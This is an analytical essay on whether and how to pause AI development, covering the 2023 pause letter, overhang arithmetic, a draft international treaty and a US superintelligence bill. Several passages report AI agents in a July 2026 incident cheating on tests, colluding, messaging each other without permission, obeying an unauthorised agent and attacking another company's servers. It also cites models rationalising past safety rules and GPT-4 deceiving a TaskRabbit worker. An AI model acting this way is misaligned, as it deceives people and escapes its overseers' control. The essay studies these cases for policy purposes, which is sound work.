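Decker's most direct claim is that AI has no realistic way to kill everyone for at least three years. Robots can't yet run power stations or build chips without people, so an AI that wanted to survive would be destroying its own life support. He also expects no sudden leap in ability, because each new model needs far more computing power than the last. He takes two dangers more seriously, though he thinks both unlikely: hackers convincing the great powers that they are at war, and people using AI to make biological weapons. (Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored his post, but he says his views are independent of it.)

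His point about robots is a good objection to an early extinction but a poor one to an early takeover, since in Christiano's scenario people work for the AI, as allies or because they are confused about who is in charge. The point also assumes that the AI plans sensibly for its own survival. But in July some agents wrecked their own test runs to help the group, and Decker's own cancer comparison describes something that kills its host.

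The argument about computing power is harder to judge. Training needs enormous resources, which should rule out the old idea of a program that becomes superintelligent overnight in someone's basement. But the largest companies already have those resources, and AI could help them get more out of the same chips. Christiano gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year, and Decker is confident that there will be no intelligence explosion, but both are guessing how much more AI could get out of those chips.

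Even if Decker is right about the three years, that doesn't mean people should wait. Christiano says better security alone would take months, possibly six to twelve. He wants companies to stop improving their training methods until that security is in place, because a thief could steal those methods and race ahead while the companies were slowing down for safety. Decker thinks stopping now would waste the careful companies' lead. They therefore disagree about when to slow down, which is a much narrower question than whether AI could ever be dangerous.

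He also argues that a pause would never end, because nobody will ever know for certain that alignment is solved. He borrows an example from the philosopher W.V.O. Quine, in which visitors to an island hear the islanders say "gavagai" when a rabbit appears. The visitors can never prove that the word means "rabbit", but they manage to talk with the islanders anyway. The example shows that certainty is too much to ask, but Bengio asks for very strong evidence, not proof, and Christiano's pause would end when security was good enough. The visitors can also correct a bad translation the next day, while a mistake with a superintelligence may not be correctable.

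### Is safety research keeping up?

Since the incident, OpenAI has been changing its training to reward models for recognising that a task is broken and then asking for help or stopping. It is also teaching them to distrust instructions from agents without the authority to give them, such as the one that posted "GO". These changes address what went wrong in July, but OpenAI accepts that future incidents may not resemble that one.

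The company also now uses its monitoring software much more widely, including on tests like the ones in July. After the most severe alarms, staff should pause the work unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. These measures limit what a misaligned model can do, but they don't make the model better aligned.

Changing the models themselves is harder, because training for one situation can affect behaviour in another. OpenAI trains some agents to work together on the same task, and it believes this training led other agents to contact each other without permission.

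Conitzer cites a similar surprise. Zheng-Xin Yong and Stephen Bach found that after harmless training on maths or programming, many open-weight models came up with reasons to ignore their own safety rules. Asked for a plan to steal customers' credit card details, for example, a model might reason that the request came from a security professional testing a shop's defences. So developers can't assume that a model that behaves safely will still do so after further training.

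Safety researchers are making progress, but there is little sign that they are getting ahead of the problem. According to Patel, Christiano expects better scoring and fixes for cheating to help for the next few generations of models, but thinks no single current approach has a better-than-even chance of controlling superintelligence. Several approaches together might do better, unless they all fail for the same reason. The companies hope that AI systems will solve the remaining problems while those systems are rapidly improving, which means relying on AI before anyone knows how far to trust it.

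### Protection depends on trust

The case for AI as a protector has the same difficulty. The break-even rule treated the risk that AI removes and the risk that it adds as separate numbers, but in practice both grow with what an AI can do and how freely it can act. OpenAI was testing the agents' ability to attack software, and in July they used it on somebody else's servers. Defenders need the same ability, because a model that can attack software can also show the software's owners what to repair.

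People don't have to trust an AI if they can check its work. Doctors can test a vaccine in a trial, and programmers can test a patch, whatever the motives of the AI that designed it. But these checks are a large part of why vaccines and patches arrive so late. An AI could remove that delay only if people let it act before they had finished checking.

On Ord's figures, if an AI whose work people always check removed a tenth of the other risks over a century, it would have to add less than about 1 per cent of existential risk to be worthwhile. An AI that acted freely and removed all the other risks could add as much as 9 per cent and still be worthwhile. Giving AI that freedom therefore makes sense only if the benefits grow faster than the danger, which depends mainly on whether its goals can be trusted.

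The benefits of AI are largest if it ends the other dangers permanently, which is why AI looked so good over a thousand years. For example, an AI could police every laboratory to prevent engineered pandemics. An AI with that much power would be nearly as hard to stop as the ones in Christiano's definition of a takeover, so people would need to be sure of its goals before giving it the job.

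## The 2023 pause letter and the ways a pause could backfire

If nobody can yet tell whether an AI's goals can be trusted, an obvious response is to stop developing AI and find out. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangerous technologies, made the best-known attempt to arrange this with an open letter in March 2023.

### What the letter asked for

The letter appeared about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. Its text, reproduced by Stein-Perlman (2023) in *FLI open letter*, said that nobody was planning for advanced AI with the care it needed. It asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported that the letter called for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies didn't act quickly.

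The institute said in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it didn't want to stop other AI research or withdraw existing products. A pause could apply to training runs above a certain amount of computation, which most researchers considered a good guide to a model's power. The institute hoped the companies would use the time to agree on how to proceed more safely. It believed they would privately welcome a pause but feared losing ground to each other.

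Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell advised on drafting the letter and signed it. The Decoder's *Musk, Wozniak, Bengio* also lists Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque of Stability AI as signatories. Within days, according to the institute, more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors had signed, though someone had maliciously added a few names.

No major AI company paused, and Musk launched a new one, xAI, that July. In late September, when the six months would have ended, GPT-4 was still the strongest publicly available model. A pause that everyone observed would therefore have made little difference to what people could use that year, though it would have delayed GPT-4's successors.

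### How opponents answered

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who invests in AI companies, replied in June 2023 with the essay "Why AI Will Save the World". He argued that it was a category error to fear that AI would decide to kill people, because machines have no evolved drive to fight for survival. He thought the greatest danger was that China would dominate AI, and he wanted America to develop AI as fast as possible. The break-in of July 2026 counts against his first point, since the agents needed no such drive to attack a company that was useful to them.

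Some people who worked on AI safety also opposed the pause. That autumn, one alignment researcher argued that safety work depends on the feedback researchers get from building a system, seeing how it misbehaves and correcting it. A pause would confine them to models no stronger than GPT-4, which this researcher thought already behaved quite well. Before 2020, alignment researchers had no general-purpose models worth studying and relied on theory and toy experiments that proved to be of little use.

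That history is a good reason to doubt that time alone produces safety. But the same researcher was confident that training would remove any secret plan to harm people, because training adjusts everything inside a model that affects its score. This process can also strengthen cheating, as later happened with OpenAI's agents.

### Bostrom's list of side effects

Bostrom lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm besides delaying AI's benefits. Several concern who would continue the work. Developers might move to less cooperative countries or work in secret. If a government exempted national security, AI research might shift from companies to the military, which would focus more on destructive uses, face less public scrutiny and perhaps do worse alignment research.

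A pause would also prolong people's exposure to existing AI. By the biosecurity forecasters' higher estimate, a one-year pause would mean another year with a 1.5 per cent chance of a large human-caused epidemic. But continuing would shorten that exposure only if stronger models helped defenders before they helped attackers, which seems unlikely in biology.

Other items on the list are political. A pause that comes too early may seem pointless and make people less willing to stop later. Badly written rules could burden safety researchers with paperwork without reducing any real danger. AI companies might unite defensively and sideline safety researchers, and some campaigners might turn violent. An economic slump could leave countries fighting over a fixed stock of resources. Bostrom adds that a failed campaign might do some good, such as persuading governments to fund safety research as a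 compromise.

He also worries that if people call for a pause, nobody listens and no catastrophe follows, the public will stop believing the warnings. The 2023 letter is a fair test of this, and so far there is little sign that the public has stopped believing them. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, recalls that the AI safety movement became more hopeful about a global pause from about 2023, because ChatGPT had made the public pay attention to AI. Constantin (2026), in *DealBook AGI panel*, reports that the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks called for a pause in frontier training in November 2026. A pause that companies observed at great expense, with nothing to show for it, might damage the cause more than a letter they ignored.

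The dangers differ according to who does the pausing. Bostrom compares three arrangements:

| Kind of pause | Main attraction | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| The leading developer stops while it is still ahead | Needs no new authority and ends when a rival catches up | The lead may last only a few months |
| One government imposes a moratorium | Can last longer | Work moves abroad or into the military |
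| Countries agree on a prohibition | Leaves developers fewer places to go | May become permanent and give its enforcers too much power |

He finds the first the most attractive, but thinks a short agreement between America and China might also help if neither is ahead when dangerous systems are close. A government could instead allow development only once a system met safety standards, but he doubts anyone could define those standards precisely enough.

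### When only the careful developers stop

The Future of Life Institute said that the six-month pause was too short for other countries to catch up. That was plausible in 2023, but it holds only if the leaders are more than six months ahead. Decker argues that if the leading companies stopped now, the companies behind them would catch up and everyone would take more risks.

Suppose the leading company would launch a system with a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and a pause would lower this to 15 per cent. If a careless rival would launch at 40 per cent, the pause reduces the risk only if the rival has less than a one-in-five chance of launching first. On those numbers, a company with a two-month lead can't safely stop for a year unless its rivals stop too.

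Alexander would prefer a global pause, ideally one lasting decades. If that is impossible, he wants the companies that take alignment seriously to stay as far ahead as they can, stop together just before superintelligence, and use all the time their lead gives them for safety research. Stopping late would let them study systems much closer to the dangerous ones and get help from those systems. He therefore disagrees that these companies should stop immediately, whatever their rivals do.

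Geoffrey Irving replies in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) that a company can halt its frontier training alone without abandoning it permanently. It could move the staff to alignment research and existing products, and resume if nobody followed. It could also define the pause to suit its own projects, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with competitors. Irving thinks that promises to pause if others do, which some people hope for instead, may be no easier to obtain, because a company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals' intentions.

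Irving's plan limits the damage if a pause fails to spread, but rivals still gain ground while the company waits to find out. Alexander's plan relies on somebody recognising the last safe moment, and they could miss it. OpenAI's agents had been leaving each other messages for two months before the company understood what was happening.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has a more basic objection to Alexander's plan. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), he says that it amounts in practice to the openly nationalistic case for winning the race, since on both views people who think they are the good side should build dangerous AI first. He thinks people should act in ways that would improve the world if everyone did the same. The problem is practical as well as moral, because if two companies each speed up to gain two months on the other, neither gets ahead and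 both reach the dangerous stage sooner.

### A year's overhang in numbers

Overhang is the easiest of these mechanisms to calculate. Suppose the compute available for the largest training run quadruples every year, and factories keep making chips while training is paused. After a one-year pause, a developer could immediately start a run four times as large as the last one.

More generally, if the pause lasts $P$ months and the developer takes $r$ months to catch up with where it would have been, it covers $P+r$ months of growth in $r$ months. Its speed, compared with normal, is

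$$\frac{P+r}{r}.$$

After a year's pause, a developer that catches up in three months moves at five times the normal speed, and one that takes a year moves at twice the normal speed.

Fifteen months after the start of a pause, the developer has about 5.7 times its original compute, the same as it would have had without pausing. If it normally releases a model every three months, then without the pause people would have had four weaker models to learn from before the one at month 15. With the pause, they would get that model without having seen the others. So the overhang makes a pause harmful only if people would have learnt more from those four models than from an extra year with the old one.

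A limit on chips would shrink the jump. Suppose developers may replace old chips but not add more, and chip performance doubles every two and a half years. Compute then grows by a factor of only 1.3 during the year, about two and a half months of normal growth. If chip purchases return to normal afterwards and catching up takes three months, the developer moves at 1.8 times the normal speed instead of five times.

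Governments could instead leave chip production unrestricted and limit how fast training runs may grow after the pause. But the idle chips would still exist, so a developer that broke the limit could use them to scale up all at once.

Better methods are harder to hold back. If they also cut the compute needed for a given result by two-thirds each year, a year's pause creates a twelvefold overhang. The limit on chips would reduce that to about fourfold. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, points out in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) that research on methods is much harder to monitor than chips. As methods improve, any compute outside the limits also becomes more powerful. In Bostrom's extreme case, a pause lasts until people can run a dangerous model on an ordinary computer, and after that nobody can control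 it.

These calculations probably overstate the problem, because researchers need large experiments to find out which methods work. A company that can't train new models also has less reason to buy chips, although it still needs some to serve its customers.

### Would a pause ever end?

Some opponents fear that investment would collapse during a pause. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, a post on the forum LessWrong, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI advances only because chips are steadily improving and investment is growing rapidly. Investment depends on momentum and market mood, so it would be hard to restart. A pause now would probably bring an AI winter, a period when funding dries up and progress slows. wolajacy would rather accept a moderate existential risk than never have superintelligence, and thinks there may not be a better chance to build it.

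The same pause can't cause both a severe winter and a large overhang, because idle chips pile up only if investors keep funding them, and in a severe winter most investors would have left. A short pause with a fixed end would probably cause more of an overhang, because companies would expect to use the chips soon. An open-ended ban is more likely to drive investors away.

Even an AI winter need not be permanent, since AI funding collapsed in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s and recovered both times. If chips improve as in the example and investment stays flat, a thousandfold growth in compute would take 25 years instead of five. At a background hazard of 0.1 per cent a year, the extra 20 years add about two percentage points of existential risk. On the impersonal view, the wait would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk from AI by more than that, but it would be much harder to justify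 on the person-affecting view.

Katja Grace, who is known for her surveys of AI researchers, thinks a pause is very unlikely to last for ever. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026) she compares people who worry that it will to a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. She argues that people won't forget about superintelligence if it is as valuable as its supporters believe. She also finds it odd to take huge risks now to keep future people from making the decision, as if they would be less able to make it.

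A precedent from the 1970s supports her side. Biologists halted some experiments with recombinant DNA, in which they combined genetic material from different sources. A 1975 conference at Asilomar in California set rules for the research and prohibited certain experiments, and the field then made great progress. The Future of Life Institute cited this in 2023 to show that a pause could work. But those scientists didn't have to persuade companies that had spent billions on the experiments.

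Nuclear power is a less comforting precedent, because regulation held it back in America for decades even though it was useful. But other countries kept building reactors, so Americans could see what they were missing. This suggests Grace is most likely to be right if some countries stay out of the pause. A tightly enforced global ban would leave no country to show that the technology could be safe, which is why Bostrom thinks such a ban is the most likely to become permanent.

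### Which mistake is worse?

Grace also argues that stopping AI too much is a tiny mistake compared with stopping it too little. She says badly designed rules often just slow development by accident, which is the smaller mistake. Whether she is right depends on how dangerous AI is and how bad a permanent stop would be.

Suppose a pause cuts the risk from AI by a fifth but might become permanent. The table gives the highest chance of permanence at which the pause would still be worthwhile, ignoring the background dangers. The third column covers the case where a permanent stop is as bad as extinction, and the last covers the case where it is half as good as a future with safe superintelligence.

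| AI risk without a pause | AI risk after a pause | Limit if a permanent stop is as bad as extinction | Limit if it is half as good as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 8% | 2.2% | 4.8% |
| 50% | 40% | 17% | Anything short of certainty |

People who put the risk near 50 per cent, as Irving does, can accept Grace's argument without being sure that the pause would end, but someone who puts it at 1 per cent needs to be almost certain that it would. The last column seems fairer than the third, since a permanent stop would leave eight billion people alive and able to change their minds. But they would still face the other dangers, which would lower these limits.

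Grace thinks involving the public is not very dangerous either, and that some of her colleagues treat the public like a wild god whose reactions nobody can predict. Experience since 2023 mildly supports her. But Bostrom worries about polarisation once a campaign becomes powerful enough to threaten large companies, and the letter never became that powerful.

### Building the brakes first

Carlsmith shares several of Bostrom's worries, including overhang, political backlash and losing ground to authoritarian countries. He worries most that international restraint would concentrate power, but he still thinks people should try hard to be able to restrain AI.

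Carlsmith treats restraint as one of three "security factors", along with safety progress (learning to develop stronger AI safely) and risk evaluation (knowing how dangerous the next step is). AI systems may soon do most alignment research, but they will also need time to do it. If developers can't make the next system safe quickly enough, progress on the other two factors won't save anyone unless developers can also stop. Carlsmith complains that people who admit this could happen, and still oppose all restraint, are in effect planning to die if it does.

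This argument supports having the ability to pause AI, but it doesn't show that governments should pause now. They could prepare ways to limit training, then wait for stronger evidence of danger. That would answer Bostrom's concern about pausing too early, as long as the evidence arrived in time and people agreed on what it meant. Carlsmith thinks the specialised supply chain for AI chips gives governments real leverage. He also warns that stopping everything is simpler than letting safety research continue and approving the next step once it is safe.

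The 2023 letter proposed a pause when there were few good tests of what a dangerous model could do, and little agreement about what researchers should achieve before development resumed.

### What a pause in 2023 could have taught

Amodei says that researchers would have had no useful work to do during a pause in 2023. He runs one of the companies that would have had to stop, but he is partly right. The agents of July 2026 worked alone for days, which GPT-4 couldn't do, so researchers in 2023 couldn't have studied how hundreds of capable agents recruit each other. They also couldn't have tested software that monitors a model's reasoning, because the models of the time didn't reason at length before answering.

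But those models already had faults worth studying. People could trick them into giving dangerous answers. According to the Future of Life Institute, GPT-4 deceived a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit into solving a CAPTCHA for it during a test before its release. Researchers could have used a pause to study deception and build better tests.

The agents' cheating was one cause of the break-in at Hugging Face, and a few more years with the models of 2023 probably wouldn't have taught OpenAI how to train it out of its later agents. But isolating agents and passing warnings between teams also went wrong that July, and engineers could have worked on both in 2023 because neither requires an advanced model.

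It is not clear that governments would have needed a pause to set up AI safety bodies. The Future of Life Institute itself accepted that its proposals for governments would take longer than six months. Britain set up the body that became AISI in November 2023 while companies carried on training models. A pause might have given such bodies time to catch up, but six months would hardly have been enough to hire the staff.

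If Amodei is right about 2023, the case for a pause has become stronger since. Researchers can now study models that cheat, cooperate without permission and recognise tests, so they would have plenty of useful work to do during a pause. But next year's models will nearly always be more informative than this year's, so a developer could use his argument to put off a pause every year. To avoid that, developers or governments would have to decide in advance which kinds of behaviour would make them stop.

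## The 2025 draft treaty: what enforcing a halt would take

A company that stops alone may only hand its lead to a careless rival, so people who want a long halt need a way to make everyone stop. The most detailed plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty of fifteen articles that the United States and China would lead. The treaty would stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, until people know how to build it safely.

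The treaty's drafters think it has to cover every country. They estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if only America stopped, and that someone elsewhere would probably catch up in a couple of years if only America and China stopped.

### Limits on training

Scher and colleagues would limit computation because inspectors can measure it. They would prefer to limit what an AI system can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. Computation is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic.

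Under the treaty, anyone could train a model with up to $10^{22}$ operations without needing permission. Between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$, American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run in advance, and developers could use only methods on an approved list. The treaty would ban larger runs, with special exemptions. It would also ban further training above $10^{23}$ operations for models that existed before the treaty.

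Many existing models already exceed the main limit. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about $3\times10^{24}$ operations, and by mid-2025 there were 50 to 100 models above $10^{24}$. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows where the danger begins, and because developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same computation. Countries have previously accepted limits below what they already had. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, made the leading naval powers scrap dozens of large warships.

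### Finding the chips

The limits would be hard to enforce unless inspectors knew where the chips were. The draft would require any group of more than sixteen H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip), or the equivalent, to be in a registered building open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect hardly any private individuals. Owners could keep their chips and continue to use them remotely.

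Scher and colleagues worked out how quickly groups of different sizes could reach the banned level, and how soon governments should register them.

| H100 chips | Time to reach $10^{24}$ operations | Target for registering them | How hard they are to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Day 1 | Easy |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Unclear |
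| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | Starting to be difficult |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Difficult |

A secret group of 1,000 chips is the most worrying case. It would cost about $31 million at the 2025 price and use roughly as much electricity as 1,000 American homes. In a year it could do about thirty times the banned amount of computation. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

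Satellites can find the largest data centres by their size, heat and power lines. To find smaller ones, governments would need sales records, interviews with technicians, undercover operations and whistleblowers, who would get asylum abroad if they needed it. New chips are easier to track because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print their finest patterns. China is building its own supply chain, which will make tracking them harder.

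Inspectors would then have to check that the chips were running existing models and not training new ones. With the methods of 2025, training a model needs much faster connections between chips than running one does, so linking the chips with slow cables could prevent training while still letting existing models run. Secure chips that report their own use might take two to five years to develop. Until then, inspectors would have to be on site, and owners would have to switch off any chips whose use nobody could verify.

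### Why the treaty also restricts research

Developers have been cutting the computation needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds every year. If they can do the same job with $g$ times less computation each year, a model that takes $10^{24}$ operations today will fit under the $10^{22}$ limit after

$$T=\frac{\ln 100}{\ln g}$$

years. At the recent pace, $g$ is 3 and $T$ is about 4.2 years. After that, anyone with sixteen chips could train in a week, without permission, a model as capable as the smallest ones the treaty bans today. If restrictions on research cut $g$ to 1.2, the limit would hold for about 25 years. So a treaty meant to last for decades depends at least as much on controlling research as on controlling chips.

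Officials could lower the limits as methods improved, but each reduction would bring smaller computers under inspection, and eventually ordinary ones. Methods can also improve suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone, the design behind modern language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of seven.

The draft treaty would restrict research on better general-purpose training methods, on training spread over many sites, and on better AI chips and ways of making them. Officials would interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in some organisations. The leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and perhaps only a few hundred are essential, so governments could plausibly keep track of them.

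Scher and colleagues admit that those enforcing a halt would be much less sure of catching a small group with a new idea and ordinary computers. One precedent they mention is also discouraging. The United States classed strong encryption as a munition until 1996, but programmers around the world had it by then.

### Models that already exist

The treaty would let people keep using open-weight models they had already downloaded and would only stop them from retraining those models on a large scale.

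That seemed safe enough in 2025, when existing models couldn't obviously do much to advance AI research. Scher and colleagues warned that if models that could do so arrived before the treaty, governments would have to control how people used AI as well as how they trained it. Such models may already have arrived. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because the company was using AI in its research.

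A treaty signed now would therefore need inspectors to know what people ask their models to do, which is much more intrusive than checking the speed of a cable. Otherwise, someone could use thousands of copies of a permitted model to search for the better training methods that human researchers were forbidden to look for.

### Which protections would survive

The draft encourages AI research for particular purposes, including medical diagnosis, drug discovery, materials science, climate modelling and self-driving cars. People could also keep using existing chatbots. The treaty would therefore affect protection against some other dangers more than others.

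| Use | What people would keep | What they would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine and vaccines | Existing models and new specialised ones | General models able to run much more of the research |
| Forecasting of storms and outbreaks | Existing models and new specialised ones | Probably little |
| Defence against hackers | Existing models that find and repair flaws | Stronger models for finding the flaws that remain |
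| Superintelligence that ends most other dangers | Nothing until the halt ends | All of it, for as long as the halt lasts |

Specialised models could still exceed the limits. ESM3, a protein model from 2024, took slightly more than $10^{24}$ operations to train, so a larger successor would need an exemption, which either America or China could veto.

Defenders against hackers might even gain, because a worldwide halt would give them time to catch up on repairs. The largest loss, in the last row, is an AI that could end nearly all other dangers. For someone looking a thousand years ahead, that was the main reason to build one, and no collection of specialised tools is likely to do the same. Someone thinking about the next few decades would lose less, because the treaty would preserve much of what AI can already do.

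### What happens when somebody cheats

A country that suspected cheating could ask for a challenge inspection, and inspectors would have to be let into the site within 24 hours of the request's approval. But every member of the Executive Council would have to approve it, and at first the only members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which inspired this part of the draft, has the better rule that an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes against it. Scher and colleagues rely partly on each country's spies to make up for such gaps.

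Punishment would start with sanctions and visa bans. If those failed, countries could sabotage the violator's computers, seize its chips or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres, even if it had never signed the treaty. Members would promise not to treat a measured attack of this kind as aggression. Scher and colleagues spell this out because they think a clear threat will deter cheating.

The precedents cited for enforcement include the Stuxnet computer virus, which wrecked Iranian centrifuges, and the air strikes on Iraq in 1998 and on Iran in 2025. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons, whereas America and China, the two countries most able to build superintelligence, both do. A promise not to retaliate would also be least reliable when it mattered most, because a falsely accused government would feel entitled to hit back.

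Suppose the treaty lasted thirty years and led to one serious crisis every ten years, each with a 1 per cent chance of nuclear war (an invented figure). The treaty would then add about a 3 per cent chance of nuclear war. Most nuclear wars would probably leave survivors, so someone mainly worried about extinction might accept this risk. Someone trying to prevent civilisational catastrophes of every kind would find it much harder to accept.

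An open breach might also leave little time to respond. A data centre with 100,000 chips could pass the treaty's limit on computation in an afternoon and reach several hundred times that limit in 100 days. If governments destroyed the chips and the factories instead, a violator might need ten years or more to rebuild them. Scher and colleagues decided against this because it would also deprive people of the AI they already have. Destroying the chips and factories would therefore make the treaty easiest to enforce, but it would also give up the most protection against other dangers.

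### How far arms control is a guide

Governments have accepted intrusive inspections from rivals they deeply distrusted. Under START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities, using about 1,400 cameras. Every commercial nuclear power plant in America has two resident government inspectors. Monitoring a few hundred large data centres would be similar work.

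Arms control can also survive some failures. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired nuclear weapons despite the Non-Proliferation Treaty, yet the treaty probably kept the number of nuclear powers lower than it would otherwise have been. If Scher and colleagues are right about superintelligence, their treaty couldn't survive even one such failure.

Nuclear inspectors also know roughly how much plutonium it takes to make a bomb, whereas nobody knows how much computation it takes to make a dangerous AI. Companies would press governments to relax the rules, because a great many of them want AI chips, while few have any use for weapons-grade uranium.

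Biological weapons are a closer comparison than missiles for the restrictions on research. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then ran a huge secret weapons programme for nearly two decades. That convention had no inspectors, so the AI treaty should do better. But it is not reassuring that a programme employing tens of thousands of people stayed hidden for so long.

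### The Sanders-Casar bill

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. Sanders had cited the Hugging Face break-in when he announced the bill, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

The bill would permanently ban any system that beats people at most mental tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause work on systems trained with $10^{25}$ or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

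The most disputed part of the bill concerns "precursor" traits, which are features that could lead to superintelligence. The bill lists six, including the ability to automate AI research or greatly speed it up, and the ability to get round restrictions and hack into computers. It would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of these traits.

| | Draft treaty | Sanders-Casar bill |
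|---|---|---|
| Where it applies | Worldwide, as far as members can enforce it | United States |
| Limit on computation | $10^{24}$ operations, with no end date | $10^{25}$ operations, until the new department is ready |
| Existing models | People may keep using them | Illegal if they have a precursor trait |
| Main penalties | Sanctions, sabotage or military action against countries | Up to 20 years in prison |

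The bill's limit on computation is ten times looser than the treaty's, but the bill could be much harsher on existing models. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues that it would outlaw the leading companies' present systems. The sponsors' press release supports this argument by describing today's models as able to hack into computers and to "automate research to build smarter AI".

The criticism is largely right about the wording. A ban on traits makes sense in principle, because computation is only a rough guide to danger, but the phrase "could lead to" superintelligence covers much ordinary AI research. A law could instead specify tests and scores, so that a company would know when it was close to breaking it. That would also make the penalties fairer, because they apply to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. An engineer could face prison for ignoring a serious risk that a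 model would develop a forbidden trait.

The ban on possession could also hurt defenders. A model like Mythos Preview would probably be illegal because of its hacking skill, so American software companies would lose it while foreign attackers kept their open-weight models. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, commits to seeking agreements with other countries and using export controls, but the American ban would take effect whether or not those agreements had been reached.

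Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI, and he thinks some Republicans might support it. It would restrict fewer protective uses of AI than the original bill, but lawmakers would still have to define recursive self-improvement, which the original doesn't do.

### The politics in 2026

The full bill has poor prospects in a Republican Congress, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight of AI, even those from some of the industry's leaders. Several employees of AI companies support the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind.

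Company leaders have mostly said they would support restraint only if everyone else stopped too. In January, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis said he would back a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were also pausing. Amodei said something similar in February about slowing down, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. A treaty with working inspections is meant to assure each party that the others have stopped.

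Chinese companies kept releasing stronger open-weight models through the summer and autumn, and no later treaty could recall them.

Scher and colleagues suggest starting with smaller steps. America and China could set up hotlines, promise not to be the first to use AI to attack the other's power grid, and tell each other about their largest data centres and training runs. Inspectors could test their methods in a few places before anyone agreed to a ban. These steps would also give governments the ability to pause that Carlsmith wants, even if they never used it. But they take time, and meanwhile the chips and training methods that a treaty would have to control keep spreading.

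### Decades of waiting

Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would give up some benefits of AI, end America's lead and hurt companies and financial markets. They hope its restrictions on research would do little harm outside AI. That seems optimistic, because AI chips and smartphone chips are made with some of the same processes, and a ban on improving those processes could slow computing in general.

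They justify these costs by the risk of extinction, arguing that even a 10 per cent chance is far above what people tolerate from nuclear power or any other industry. At a background hazard of 0.1 per cent a year, a thirty-year halt adds about three percentage points of existential risk. If a successful superintelligence would end that hazard, the halt makes humanity safer as long as it lowers the risk from AI from 10 per cent to below about 7. If the risk from AI starts at 50 per cent, lowering it to 48 is enough.

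The balance is different for people alive today. At the present rate, nearly two billion people would die during those thirty years, and a successful superintelligence might have saved many of them. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that hurrying saves nobody if the AI then kills everyone. Scher and colleagues say a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they want a treaty that can last longer in case the problem proves hard.

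The draft has no end date. Members would review the treaty every three years, and they might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had a years-long record of success and governments had strong controls on misuse. But the Executive Council would need consensus to change the treaty, so either America or China could keep the restrictions in place even if the other thought them unnecessary.

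A country could leave with a year's notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large groups of AI chips and its advanced chip-making machines. After it left, other countries could still attack it if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. These rules make it hard to leave the treaty to race ahead, but they would also stop a country that had found a safe way to build superintelligence and couldn't convince the other members.

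## Centralised control of AI versus widely shared defences

The draft treaty would let two governments decide who may build advanced AI, and for how long. Whether anyone should have that much power depends partly on how dangerous the world would be without it. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom argued that civilisation may one day need even stricter controls to survive the technologies it invents.

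### A black ball in the urn

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are helpful technologies, grey balls do moderate harm or have mixed effects, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He thinks people have avoided drawing a black ball mainly through luck, and that they can't uninvent a technology once they have drawn it.

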